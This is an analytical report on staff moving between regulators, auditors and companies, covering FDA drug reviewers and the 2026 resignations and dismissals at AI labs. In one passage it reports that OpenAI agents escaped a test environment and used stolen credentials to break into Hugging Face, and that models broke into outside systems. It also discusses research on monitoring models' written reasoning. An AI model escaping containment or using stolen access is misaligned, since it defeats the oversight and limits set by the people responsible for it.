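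An AI evaluator who joins a lab to get models ready for release would be in a similar position to the finance chief. Christiano's seat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more like a seat on an audit committee. If the audit findings also apply to AI labs, members like him could make a lab's oversight better informed, but they might also be slow to replace an evaluator they used to work with.

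## Drug reviewers who join the drug industry

A drug reviewer helps decide whether a company may sell its product at all, whereas an audit inspector criticises work that a firm has already finished. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

After the last trials in patients, the company sends its results to the FDA, which gives them to a team of specialists such as doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) explains that each reviewer writes an evaluation of one part of the application and makes a recommendation, which supervisors and directors then consider. Reviewers can ask the company directly for more information. If the team can't decide, it can ask a committee of outside experts. The FDA aims to finish within ten months, or six for drugs it gives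 priority. If it turns a drug down, the company can fix the problems and try again.

The evidence for a drug often leaves room for judgement. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours in 40 of 100 patients, but the trial ended too early to show whether they lived longer. A reviewer has to judge whether the shrinkage is likely to mean longer life, and whether the benefit outweighs the side effects. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who studies drug approvals, said in KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* that such cases give reviewers a lot of autonomy. Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner until 2011, disagreed, saying that so many people examine each decision that it would be very difficult for one person to do something inappropriate without getting caught. Both may be right, since a reviewer can't approve a drug alone, but her superiors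 may never hear of a doubt she leaves out of her evaluation.

Drug companies have good reason to want a former FDA reviewer's experience. Yang cites estimates that a new drug takes about 12 years and more than $1 billion to develop, and that each day's delay in approval costs a company $1 million on average. A former reviewer can predict the FDA's questions, so the company can answer them before it applies. She may also still have friends at the agency. Medical Xpress' *FDA staff leaving for industry jobs given 'behind the scenes' lobbying advice* (2024) describes a BMJ investigation that covered two officials who had worked on COVID-19 vaccine approvals. The BMJ found that FDA ethics staff told them, as they were leaving for Moderna, how they could still influence the agency indirectly.

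### Counting the moves

For a count published in The BMJ in 2016, Prasad and his colleague Jeffrey Bien identified 55 reviewers who had worked on approvals of blood and cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010, and looked up their jobs in the winter of 2015–16. According to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, 27 were still at the FDA and 26 had left, which leaves two unexplained. Of the 26 who left, 15 (58%) had gone to work or consult for the drug industry, or 27% of the whole group. The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad couldn't find current jobs for eight people.

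The FDA keeps its drug rejections secret, so Bien and Prasad could count only reviewers of drugs it approved. They also had no comparison group, such as cancer specialists who leave university hospitals, many of whom presumably join drug companies too.

In Science's *FDA's revolving door* (2018), the journalist Charles Piller looked at 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left for new jobs. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that 11 of them (69%) went on to work or consult for companies whose drugs they had reviewed.

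Yang's much larger sample suggests a lower figure. It includes 142 reviewers who went to drug companies. At most 32 of them (23%) joined a company whose drug they had reviewed, because only 32 pairings of a reviewer with an application involved a company that later hired that reviewer. Yang's figure leaves out consulting, and Yang thinks the sample may under-represent such people. Piller's sample of 16 is too small to give a reliable percentage.

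Companies can also reward people who never worked for the FDA. In a companion article, Science (2018) examined 107 doctors who had voted on drugs as members of the FDA's outside committees. Over nearly four years, 40 received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Seven received more than $1 million. But the article didn't test whether the doctors who later got money had voted differently from the others.

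*The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) has the broadest count, covering people appointed between 2004 and 2020 to the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. Fifteen percent came straight from private industry and 32% left for it. These figures are very little evidence about drug reviewers, who are mostly career staff, because the people counted were political appointees, according to Axios' *1 in 3 HHS appointees leave for industry jobs, study finds* (2023). The net flow to industry was also largest at two agencies that don't approve drugs, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agency that runs Medicare.

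### Do departing reviewers approve worse drugs?

To find out whether reviewers who join drug companies had been strict, lenient or neither, a researcher has to look at what happened to the drugs they reviewed. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched for peer-reviewed research on what influences approvals apart from the trials. They found 15 studies, none of which had tested the effect of staff moving between the FDA and industry. They excluded dissertations, as well as studies of safety warnings and withdrawals.

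Yang's doctoral dissertation tests it, and seems to be the only study that does. It covers 724 reviewers and 1,121 drugs whose applications the FDA reviewed between 2009 and 2019. Yang compared reviewers who later joined drug companies with reviewers who didn't, when both had worked on applications from the same company. Yang treated a large number of adverse-event reports, which record bad reactions in patients who took a drug, as a sign that the review had been lax.

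| Reviewers who later joined drug companies | Approval at the first attempt | Review time | Adverse-event reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No clear difference | About 3% longer (15 days) | About 10% more |
| Junior | No clear difference | About 5% longer | No clear difference |
| Senior | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 17% more |

The results for junior reviewers fit the human-capital hypothesis, and those for senior reviewers fit the rent-seeking hypothesis. Senior staff have more say in the decision, so they have more to offer a company. The evidence for the 10% figure is weak because the figure is not statistically significant at the usual threshold once Yang adjusts for differences between drugs and reviewers, but the result for senior reviewers is firmer.

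But reviewers aren't assigned to drugs at random. Companies may be most eager to hire cancer specialists, for example, and cancer drugs tend to have severe side effects. The drugs these reviewers approved would then have more adverse-event reports even if the reviewers were strict. Yang adjusted for many features of each drug, but apparently not for the disease it treats.

A second test partly answers this objection because it compares applications handled by the same reviewer. Yang assumed that people like to work near home and so find nearby companies more attractive as future employers. Reviewers who later joined industry took longer to review applications from companies close to their eventual employer, and those drugs also had more adverse-event reports. The same was true of companies close to the college where they first studied. Reviewers who didn't join industry showed no such pattern.

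The measures are still crude. Widely used drugs get more adverse-event reports, and Yang could adjust only for use by Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. Review time covers the whole application, which typically had six or seven reviewers from the sample, so the extra 15 days may not be due to the reviewer who later left. Yang also relied on LinkedIn and could trace only 724 of 1,738 reviewers. Because refusals are secret, the data include only drugs that were eventually approved, so they leave out any case where a reviewer helped keep a dangerous drug off the market.

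Approvals can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to reviewers' later jobs. One study that Forrest and colleagues reviewed found that drugs approved in the two months before an official deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings later or be withdrawn for safety reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers' later jobs predict warnings or withdrawals.

### Curtis Wright and OxyContin

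The best-known individual case is Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the review of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. The FDA approved it in December 1995. The label said that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", although the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, had not tested this in a trial. Purdue's sales staff emphasized the claim. But people soon learned that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once, and in 2001 the FDA removed the sentence and added its strongest kind of warning. By then Wright had left the FDA. He worked briefly at another drug company, then joined Purdue about three years after the approval.

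Those facts are well documented. In a 2006 internal memo, federal prosecutors investigating Purdue also alleged that its employees had spent several days near Wright's office helping him write parts of his review. The prosecutors never charged Wright with a crime.

No known document shows that Purdue promised Wright a job while he was reviewing OxyContin, though many people have inferred that the job was his reward for doing the company a favour. The sentence on the label was valuable to Purdue, but it isn't clear who wrote it. Wright's review also concluded that OxyContin had no significant advantage over ordinary oxycodone except that patients took it less often, which is some evidence against a favour. Officials could have sincerely believed the label's claim, because an older slow-release opioid, MS Contin, had been on sale for about ten years without much known abuse. Someone more senior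 than Wright also had to sign the approval.

If the prosecutors' account is right, Wright's independence was questionable long before he changed jobs. This may have been cultural capture, which a ban on reviewers taking industry jobs wouldn't have prevented.

### The case for letting reviewers leave

Sharfstein told KFF Health News that companies are very nervous about the FDA and need people who understand how it works. Former officials can make sure a company has done all the relevant research before it applies. This saves the FDA time and may spare patients a badly designed trial.

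Yang found some support for this view. As companies gained more former reviewers, they won approval at the first attempt more often and their new drugs had fewer adverse-event reports. Experience from junior reviewers was associated with fewer reports but not with more first-time approvals, while experience from senior reviewers was associated with more first-time approvals but no significant drop in reports. The junior reviewers may have helped companies make better drugs, while the senior ones may have helped them present their evidence more clearly or may have had influence with former colleagues. Yang found no evidence of such influence, but the data can't rule it out.

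Defenders of these moves also point to pay. A former head of the FDA's drug centre said that companies can pay FDA staff twice what the agency does. Some specialists probably accept the lower salary because they expect to earn more later, so a ban on industry jobs might keep them from joining the agency at all. A ban would also waste the training of those who leave. When Peter Marks, who had run the FDA's vaccine centre, joined the drug company Eli Lilly in 2025, the consultant Steven Grossman asked in an email quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's Lost Leaders* whether Marks should "become a used car salesman" instead.

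This defence is stronger for junior reviewers than for senior officials, who have more discretion to abuse. Karas (2023) therefore argues in *FDA's Revolving Door* for several layers of checks on senior officials' decisions.

### Drug reviewers and AI evaluators

Like a drug reviewer, an evaluator at the UK or US government institute examines a company's product before the public can use it, but the two work in very different circumstances.

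| | FDA drug reviewer | Evaluator at a government AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The FDA can forbid the sale of a drug | Neither institute can forbid a release |
| Written standards | The law requires evidence from well-controlled trials, and the FDA publishes detailed guidance | Labs mostly set their own thresholds |
| Review by others | A team, its supervisors and sometimes an outside committee | Colleagues, but no outside committee that votes in public |
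| Public records | The FDA publishes reviews of approved drugs, often with reviewers' names | Many results stay confidential |

A lab can release a model even if the institute objects, so it gains less from a lenient evaluator than a drug company does from a lenient reviewer. It still gains something, because a bad report could embarrass the lab or alarm its customers.

Leniency would also be harder to detect in AI evaluation, because an evaluator with few written standards can go easy on a lab without breaking any rule. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon in three of 100 attempts. The evaluator has to decide whether that is a failure and how much the help would add to what is already online. A drug reviewer makes similar judgements, but usually against a target that the company and the FDA discussed before the trial began.

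However, this outside check on the FDA has weakened. Forrest and colleagues cite a finding that advisory committees reviewed 59% of new drugs in 2011 but only 6% in 2021. An AI institute that copied these committees would therefore also need a rule about when to use them.

The revolving door is harder to study in AI than in drug regulation, partly because the public records differ. Yang could connect reviewers to drugs because the FDA had published their names, and could look for harm afterwards because doctors and patients report bad reactions for years. Yang could also compare many employers, since the drugs came from 452 companies. AI has only a few frontier labs and no equally established system for reporting harm. If a government later lets its institute block releases, a lenient evaluator will become much more valuable to a lab. The institute could check for favours only if it had already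 been recording who made each judgement and where they went to work next.

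## Resignations, dismissals and blocked appointments in AI

A record of where evaluators go next would not explain why they left. In 2026 several employees publicly quit AI labs over safety, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the US government chose a former lab employee to run its testing institute and replaced him within days. Decisions like these affect which norms an organisation ends up with, because people it turns away can't bring their norms into it, and it may drop a norm once the people who defended it have left.

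### Leaving or objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation people depend on gets worse, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Nigeria's state railway had puzzled him because it stayed bad even as it lost customers to trucks. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched first, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. The honest financial advisers who left firms with rising misconduct may have had a similar effect.

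A researcher who resigns publicly can warn others, but she loses her say in later launch decisions. How much that matters depends on how her colleagues would vote. Suppose 11 people vote on whether to release a model, and six want to wait for test results. If one of the six resigns and the lab replaces her with someone who favors launching, the vote changes from 6–5 for waiting to 6–5 for launching. If only two of the 11 want to wait and one of them resigns, the result stays the same, and a public warning may be the most useful thing she can do. Real decisions are rarely this simple, and an outvoted objector who stays may still persuade colleagues later.

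Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who quits a lab still has to live with whatever it builds, unlike a railway customer who switches to trucks. She therefore has a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst, and that reason gets stronger as the lab gets more dangerous. Hirschman thought people could talk themselves into staying far too long this way. For example, some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and discounted their objections as predictable.

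### Collin Burns and the US institute

Collin Burns was one of the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and he later worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had already started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still being onboarded when the department chose Fall. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes a director "hired and then fired within days".

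The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a recent Anthropic employee away from tests of Anthropic's models, and recusal could have done this, as it did for Christiano. If the Post is right, the White House objected to Burns because his old employer was quarrelling with the administration, not because he might go easy on the company. In that case, officials chose a director partly by political standing. CAISI also lost someone who had seen safety research inside two leading labs. Other researchers at a lab that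 falls out with the government may decide not to apply. Counts of job moves leave these people out, so the total effect of one blocked appointment is very hard to measure.

Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In November the institute, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head. The Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Burns might not have been able to prevent any of this, since a director has little power to resist the White House when it can remove them in days.

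### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from making the company look powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI as well. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right.

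He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would do so under pressure. His warning was mostly a forecast, and the public learned fairly little from it that only an employee could know. A confidentiality agreement may have kept him from saying more.

Coxon's resignation prompted colleagues who had stayed to speak up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both were criticising their current employer, and they knew more about its plans than Coxon, who had been there only since spring.

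*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the audiences for several such resignations. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about one million. According to Tech Brew (2026), Sharma was one of at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who resigned publicly within about a week, though not all for the same reason. Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI because it had put advertisements in ChatGPT.

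Lichtenberg thinks Coxon had better timing than the others, and doubts that the argument was better. By September a large majority of Americans opposed new data centres near them, so many people were ready to hear bad news about AI. Senators of both parties responded within about two days. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. If that is how the post spread, its huge audience is weak evidence of the actual danger.

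David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. A week later he told National Public Radio that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

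Robinson's main objection was to OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems get more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Unlike Coxon, Robinson was describing something he had watched happen a dozen times. When he left, OpenAI lost the person who knew best how its safety reports came together, and his successor may find it harder to tell when a launch team is leaving something out.

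Robinson wants labs to be as careful as nuclear plants. American nuclear plants became more careful under pressure from an insurer, a regulator and their rivals' chief executives. An essay by a former employee exerts much less pressure than any of those.

On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, went further in an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took this advice, institutes and auditors could hire much more easily. The labs would be in the position of Hirschman's railway, because only people who agreed with Bengio would leave, and those who stayed might be more likely to share the same blind spots. Whether his advice is good depends largely on what safety staff achieve at labs now. If they often stop dangerous releases, their departure would make such releases more likely, but if managers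 mostly overrule them, they may be doing more to make the labs look responsible than to make them safe.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three employees: Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, who worked on OpenAI's own investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who managed programmes on its safety team.

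OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, after the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not publicly explained what each person did.

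The researchers have given more detail, mostly in that letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in posts described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| Researcher | Earlier work at an institute or auditor | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
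| Korbak | UK AISI | OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Wang | UK AISI | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | Apollo Research | He believes that all three put safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and senior people knew about his work with other companies |

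All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to The Information, a technology news site. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may overlap. He could have told METR something that OpenAI considers confidential while believing that his job required it. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation as the work went on. The dispute is then about whether a clear rule existed when he sent the messages, and whether OpenAI had let other people do the same thing. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the policies and the messages, but it may have legal reasons not to. An employer could also cite confidentiality as a pretext for dismissing inconvenient people, because outsiders can't check the charge without seeing the confidential material.

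OpenAI has made a similar charge before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 dismissal from the company, where he was a safety researcher. Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board. The company dismissed him for leaking. He said the document it accused him of leaking contained nothing secret, and that OpenAI had told him it wouldn't have dismissed him without the memo. His account is also one-sided, and two disputed cases are too few to show a pattern.

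### Where the three had worked before

Before OpenAI dismissed them, all three researchers had worked for organisations that test AI labs' models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at UK AISI and returned to OpenAI in 2025. In the letter, Korbak mentions an earlier job at Anthropic but not one at a government institute. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) lists him at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research.

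That paper is about whether people can monitor AI models by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer. Korbak and Balesni, its lead authors, wrote it with Barnes from METR, Irving from UK AISI, and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so they already had contacts at most of the leading labs and testing bodies before they joined OpenAI. Balesni went on to work with other companies on commitments to keep this reasoning readable, which would be hard to do without such contacts.

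People who come from an institute or an auditor may also bring a norm about how much a lab should tell outsiders. Someone who has spent years asking labs for information knows how little an evaluator can do without it, and is likely to share more when outsiders ask her. The lab may see this as carelessness with secrets. This explanation fits Korbak's case well but not Wang's, which is about an inbox. OpenAI also hired all three knowing where they had worked. If a large share of its safety staff came from similar places, it isn't surprising that these three did.

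After leaving UK AISI, which had a team working on safety cases, Wang co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Like Irving, she may have helped spread the practice between organisations, though she moved from an institute to a lab. The letter doesn't mention which team she led in Britain, so she may have learned about safety cases elsewhere.

The dismissals could discourage others from following the same route. A tester at UK AISI who is thinking of joining a lab may now worry that she could lose the job for staying in touch with former colleagues. The researchers write that their former colleagues at OpenAI are already afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but they are also well placed to know. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if the company was right to dismiss the researchers.

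### Reasons to stay and reasons to leave

Some people join labs to change them. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had often criticised the AI industry, went to OpenAI to work on its policy and internal governance. He called the frontier lab "a new kind of institution" that he had a chance to shape, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board shortly before Bengio told people to leave. Board members and employees can see unreleased models and ask about problems before the public knows about them. At KPMG a partner ended the cheating by raising her suspicions inside the firm.

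Employees can also object as a group. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By the dismissed researchers' count, 394 signatories worked at OpenAI, and Wang had come up with the word "pacing". A lab can hardly dismiss 394 people for signing a letter, so each of them took a much smaller risk than Coxon did. Politicians may also take a warning more seriously from people still building the technology.

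But the letter was a mild form of objection. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so the employees who signed weren't defying their bosses. Some signatories had the power to slow down their own companies, yet they asked the government to act. That makes sense if each lab is afraid to slow down alone, but it also let everyone sign without immediately changing anything at work.

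The main reasons to leave are independence and the freedom to warn people. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, said he expected to have more impact at a nonprofit, where he could publish freely. A former employee's criticism is also easier to trust, because nobody can fire her for it. But models change every few months, so a warning based on what she saw may lose much of its value within a year.

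### Whether either has changed a lab

OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, got little of what it wanted, whether its members stayed or left. In 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of its computing power. The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. When Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, he wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that the company responded to his departure and that of his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, with reassurances about safety. At least eight more safety researchers, including Burns, left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said that the resignations had decimated the group.

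A threat to leave has worked at least once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. The employees won because the company couldn't have carried on without them, whereas it could carry on without a few safety researchers. They also used their power against the board, which was supposed to hold the chief executive to account.

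The best-documented change made by someone who joined a lab is Karnofsky's rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which made the policy less strict. People who join labs can therefore influence them, but not always toward more caution. The public record probably understates what cautious employees achieve, because a prevented accident is harder to attribute to someone than a policy change.

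In 2026 the quickest changes followed incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests after their models had broken into outside systems that summer, weeks before Coxon resigned. The change most likely to have come from a resignation is Altman's commitment on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Coxon may have hastened it, but METR had published its report on the Hugging Face break-in about two weeks earlier, and Korbak, then still at OpenAI, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. The commitment could owe as much to Korbak as to Coxon, or more to the break-in than to either. Evaluators can check whether OpenAI keeps it by asking for a document that an employee in the same role could open.

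## Why shared backgrounds can produce shared mistakes

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as OpenAI employees. An evaluator with that access may still overlook what the employees overlook if she learned to test models where they did. This is an example of correlated error, the tendency of several judges to be wrong about the same things. Staff movement can increase correlated error even when the people who move are honest, strict and uninterested in their next job.

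### What mixing does on its own

Suppose two organisations are the same size, and 80% of staff in the first follow a certain practice, compared with 20% in the second. Every year, each sends a random tenth of its staff to the other, and nobody changes their habits. After one year, 74% of staff in the first organisation follow the practice (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) and 26% in the second, so the gap has fallen from 60 percentage points to 48.

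If each organisation sends a share m of its staff, the rule is:

gap next year = (1 − 2m) × gap this year

With m at 10%, the gap shrinks by a fifth every year. After five years, it is about 20 points, with about 60% following the practice in one organisation and 40% in the other. The average across the two stays at 50%.

The arithmetic is the same for good and bad practices. Suppose the practice is to test a model's safeguards only in English, which would miss dangerous answers in other languages. At the start, four in five people at the second organisation avoid this mistake and might notice it in the first one's work. Five years later, only three in five do. Staff movement makes practice more alike, but it improves practice only if people can tell which way works and are willing to copy it. Financial advisers seem to copy bad conduct more readily than good.

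### How quickly newcomers should fit in

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) used a computer simulation to study how an organisation and its members learn from each other. The simulated world has 30 facts, each with two possible values. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organisation also has official views on these facts, which March calls its code. The code starts out blank.

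In each round, members who disagree with the official view may adopt it, with a probability that represents how fast the organisation socialises them. Meanwhile, the official view shifts towards the majority opinion of the members who are right about more facts than it is, although nobody observes the facts directly.

Everyone eventually agrees, but sometimes on false beliefs. The organisation ends up knowing most when it learns quickly from its members and they adopt its view slowly. Adopting it quickly helps each member at first, because the official view is usually better than their own. But the organisation can learn only from people who disagree with it, so once everyone has adopted its view, its remaining errors are permanent.

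March then let some members leave in each round and replaced them with recruits who had random beliefs. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover made the official view more accurate. When it was slow, turnover did harm, because the organisation lost people before it had learned enough from them. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because one was occasionally right where the official view was wrong. A later extension of the simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that a little turnover helps offset fast socialisation.

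Turnover mattered most when the facts kept changing. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the official view improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance, because once everybody agreed, nobody noticed the changes. With 10% turnover per round, the official view stayed moderately accurate. AI models change quickly too, and an evaluator whose staff all agree on how to test last year's models may be slow to see that the tests no longer work.

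However, the recruits in March's model come from outside and hold random beliefs. March warned that turnover would be much less useful if the organisation chose recruits who already resembled it. A government institute that replaces one former OpenAI tester with another gains little variety. It still gains know-how, which the recruits in March's model lack, so the most skilled candidate may also add the least variety.

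People also have little reason to maintain views that differ from their colleagues'. In a version of the model with fast and slow learners, the slow learners contributed most of the useful disagreement, but the fast learners gained most of the knowledge. Similarly, a tester who keeps questioning her new employer's methods may help the institute more than she helps her own career.

### Whether researchers can talk too much

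The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a different simulation to study how researchers share results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains it with a medical example. Doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one whose success rate they don't know. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then uses her patients' results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with to update her belief by the rules of probability.

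In Zollman's simulation the new drug is slightly better, working 50.1% of the time. If all the doctors share all their results, a run of bad luck with the new drug can persuade every one of them to drop it. Nobody then collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring, and each hears only from her two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly, and somebody is likely to still be prescribing the new drug when better results come in. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to reach a conclusion but were more likely to reach the right one.

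Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with other numbers and found that the ring's advantage was fragile. With six doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, it fell to about two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and nearly disappeared at 53%. Larger groups and larger batches of data also weakened it. They concluded that cutting communication is generally poor advice. They still found that groups do better on hard problems if their members keep different opinions for a while.

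Zollman now takes a similar view, writing in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, that there is no simple relationship between how connected a group is and how accurate its beliefs are. Variety is valuable on difficult problems but nearly useless on easy ones, and preserving it slows agreement and can split a group into hostile camps. In several laboratory experiments, groups of people sometimes got better results when they could see less of each other's work.

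Some questions in AI testing are probably hard in this sense, because a dangerous behaviour may appear once in thousands of attempts and only a handful of organisations are looking for it. Evaluators could preserve variety by writing down their own conclusions before reading anyone else's. Keeping results secret would be a bad way to do this, because an evaluator that finds a serious flaw should tell the others at once.

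Another option is close teams with loose ties between them. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models groups whose members talk constantly among themselves but only occasionally hear from other groups. Each group settles on one course of action, which can differ from group to group, and when conditions change the groups do much better than a population in which every tie is strong. An occasional secondment between a lab and an institute resembles one of these loose ties, while a job market in which most senior people have worked together is closer to the population with only strong ties.

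### What agreement among judges is worth

Three auditors who approve the same model seem to provide more assurance than one. How much more depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent judges has an error variance of v/n. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

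Dividing v by this gives the number of independent judges who would be equally informative:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, five judges are only as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and a group of any size is never more informative than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found for estimates of many kinds that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

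Suppose three reviewers examine a model with 1,000 flaws, and each misses 200. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the flaws, or 0.8%, which is eight flaws. If half of each reviewer's misses instead come from a blind spot all three share, they all miss the 100 flaws in it and about one other, or about 10% of the total. That is more than 12 times as many as before, even though each reviewer still misses only 200.

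A fourth reviewer of the same quality with the same blind spot would find at most one or two more flaws. A weaker reviewer who misses 400 flaws, scattered at random, would leave only about 40 undiscovered. When a team already has three people who trained together, the most useful addition may be someone less accomplished who trained elsewhere.

### Measurements from AI judges

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for the people who audit AI labs, but researchers have measured it for AI models that grade answers. Developers now often use these models in panels, hoping that different models will catch different errors.

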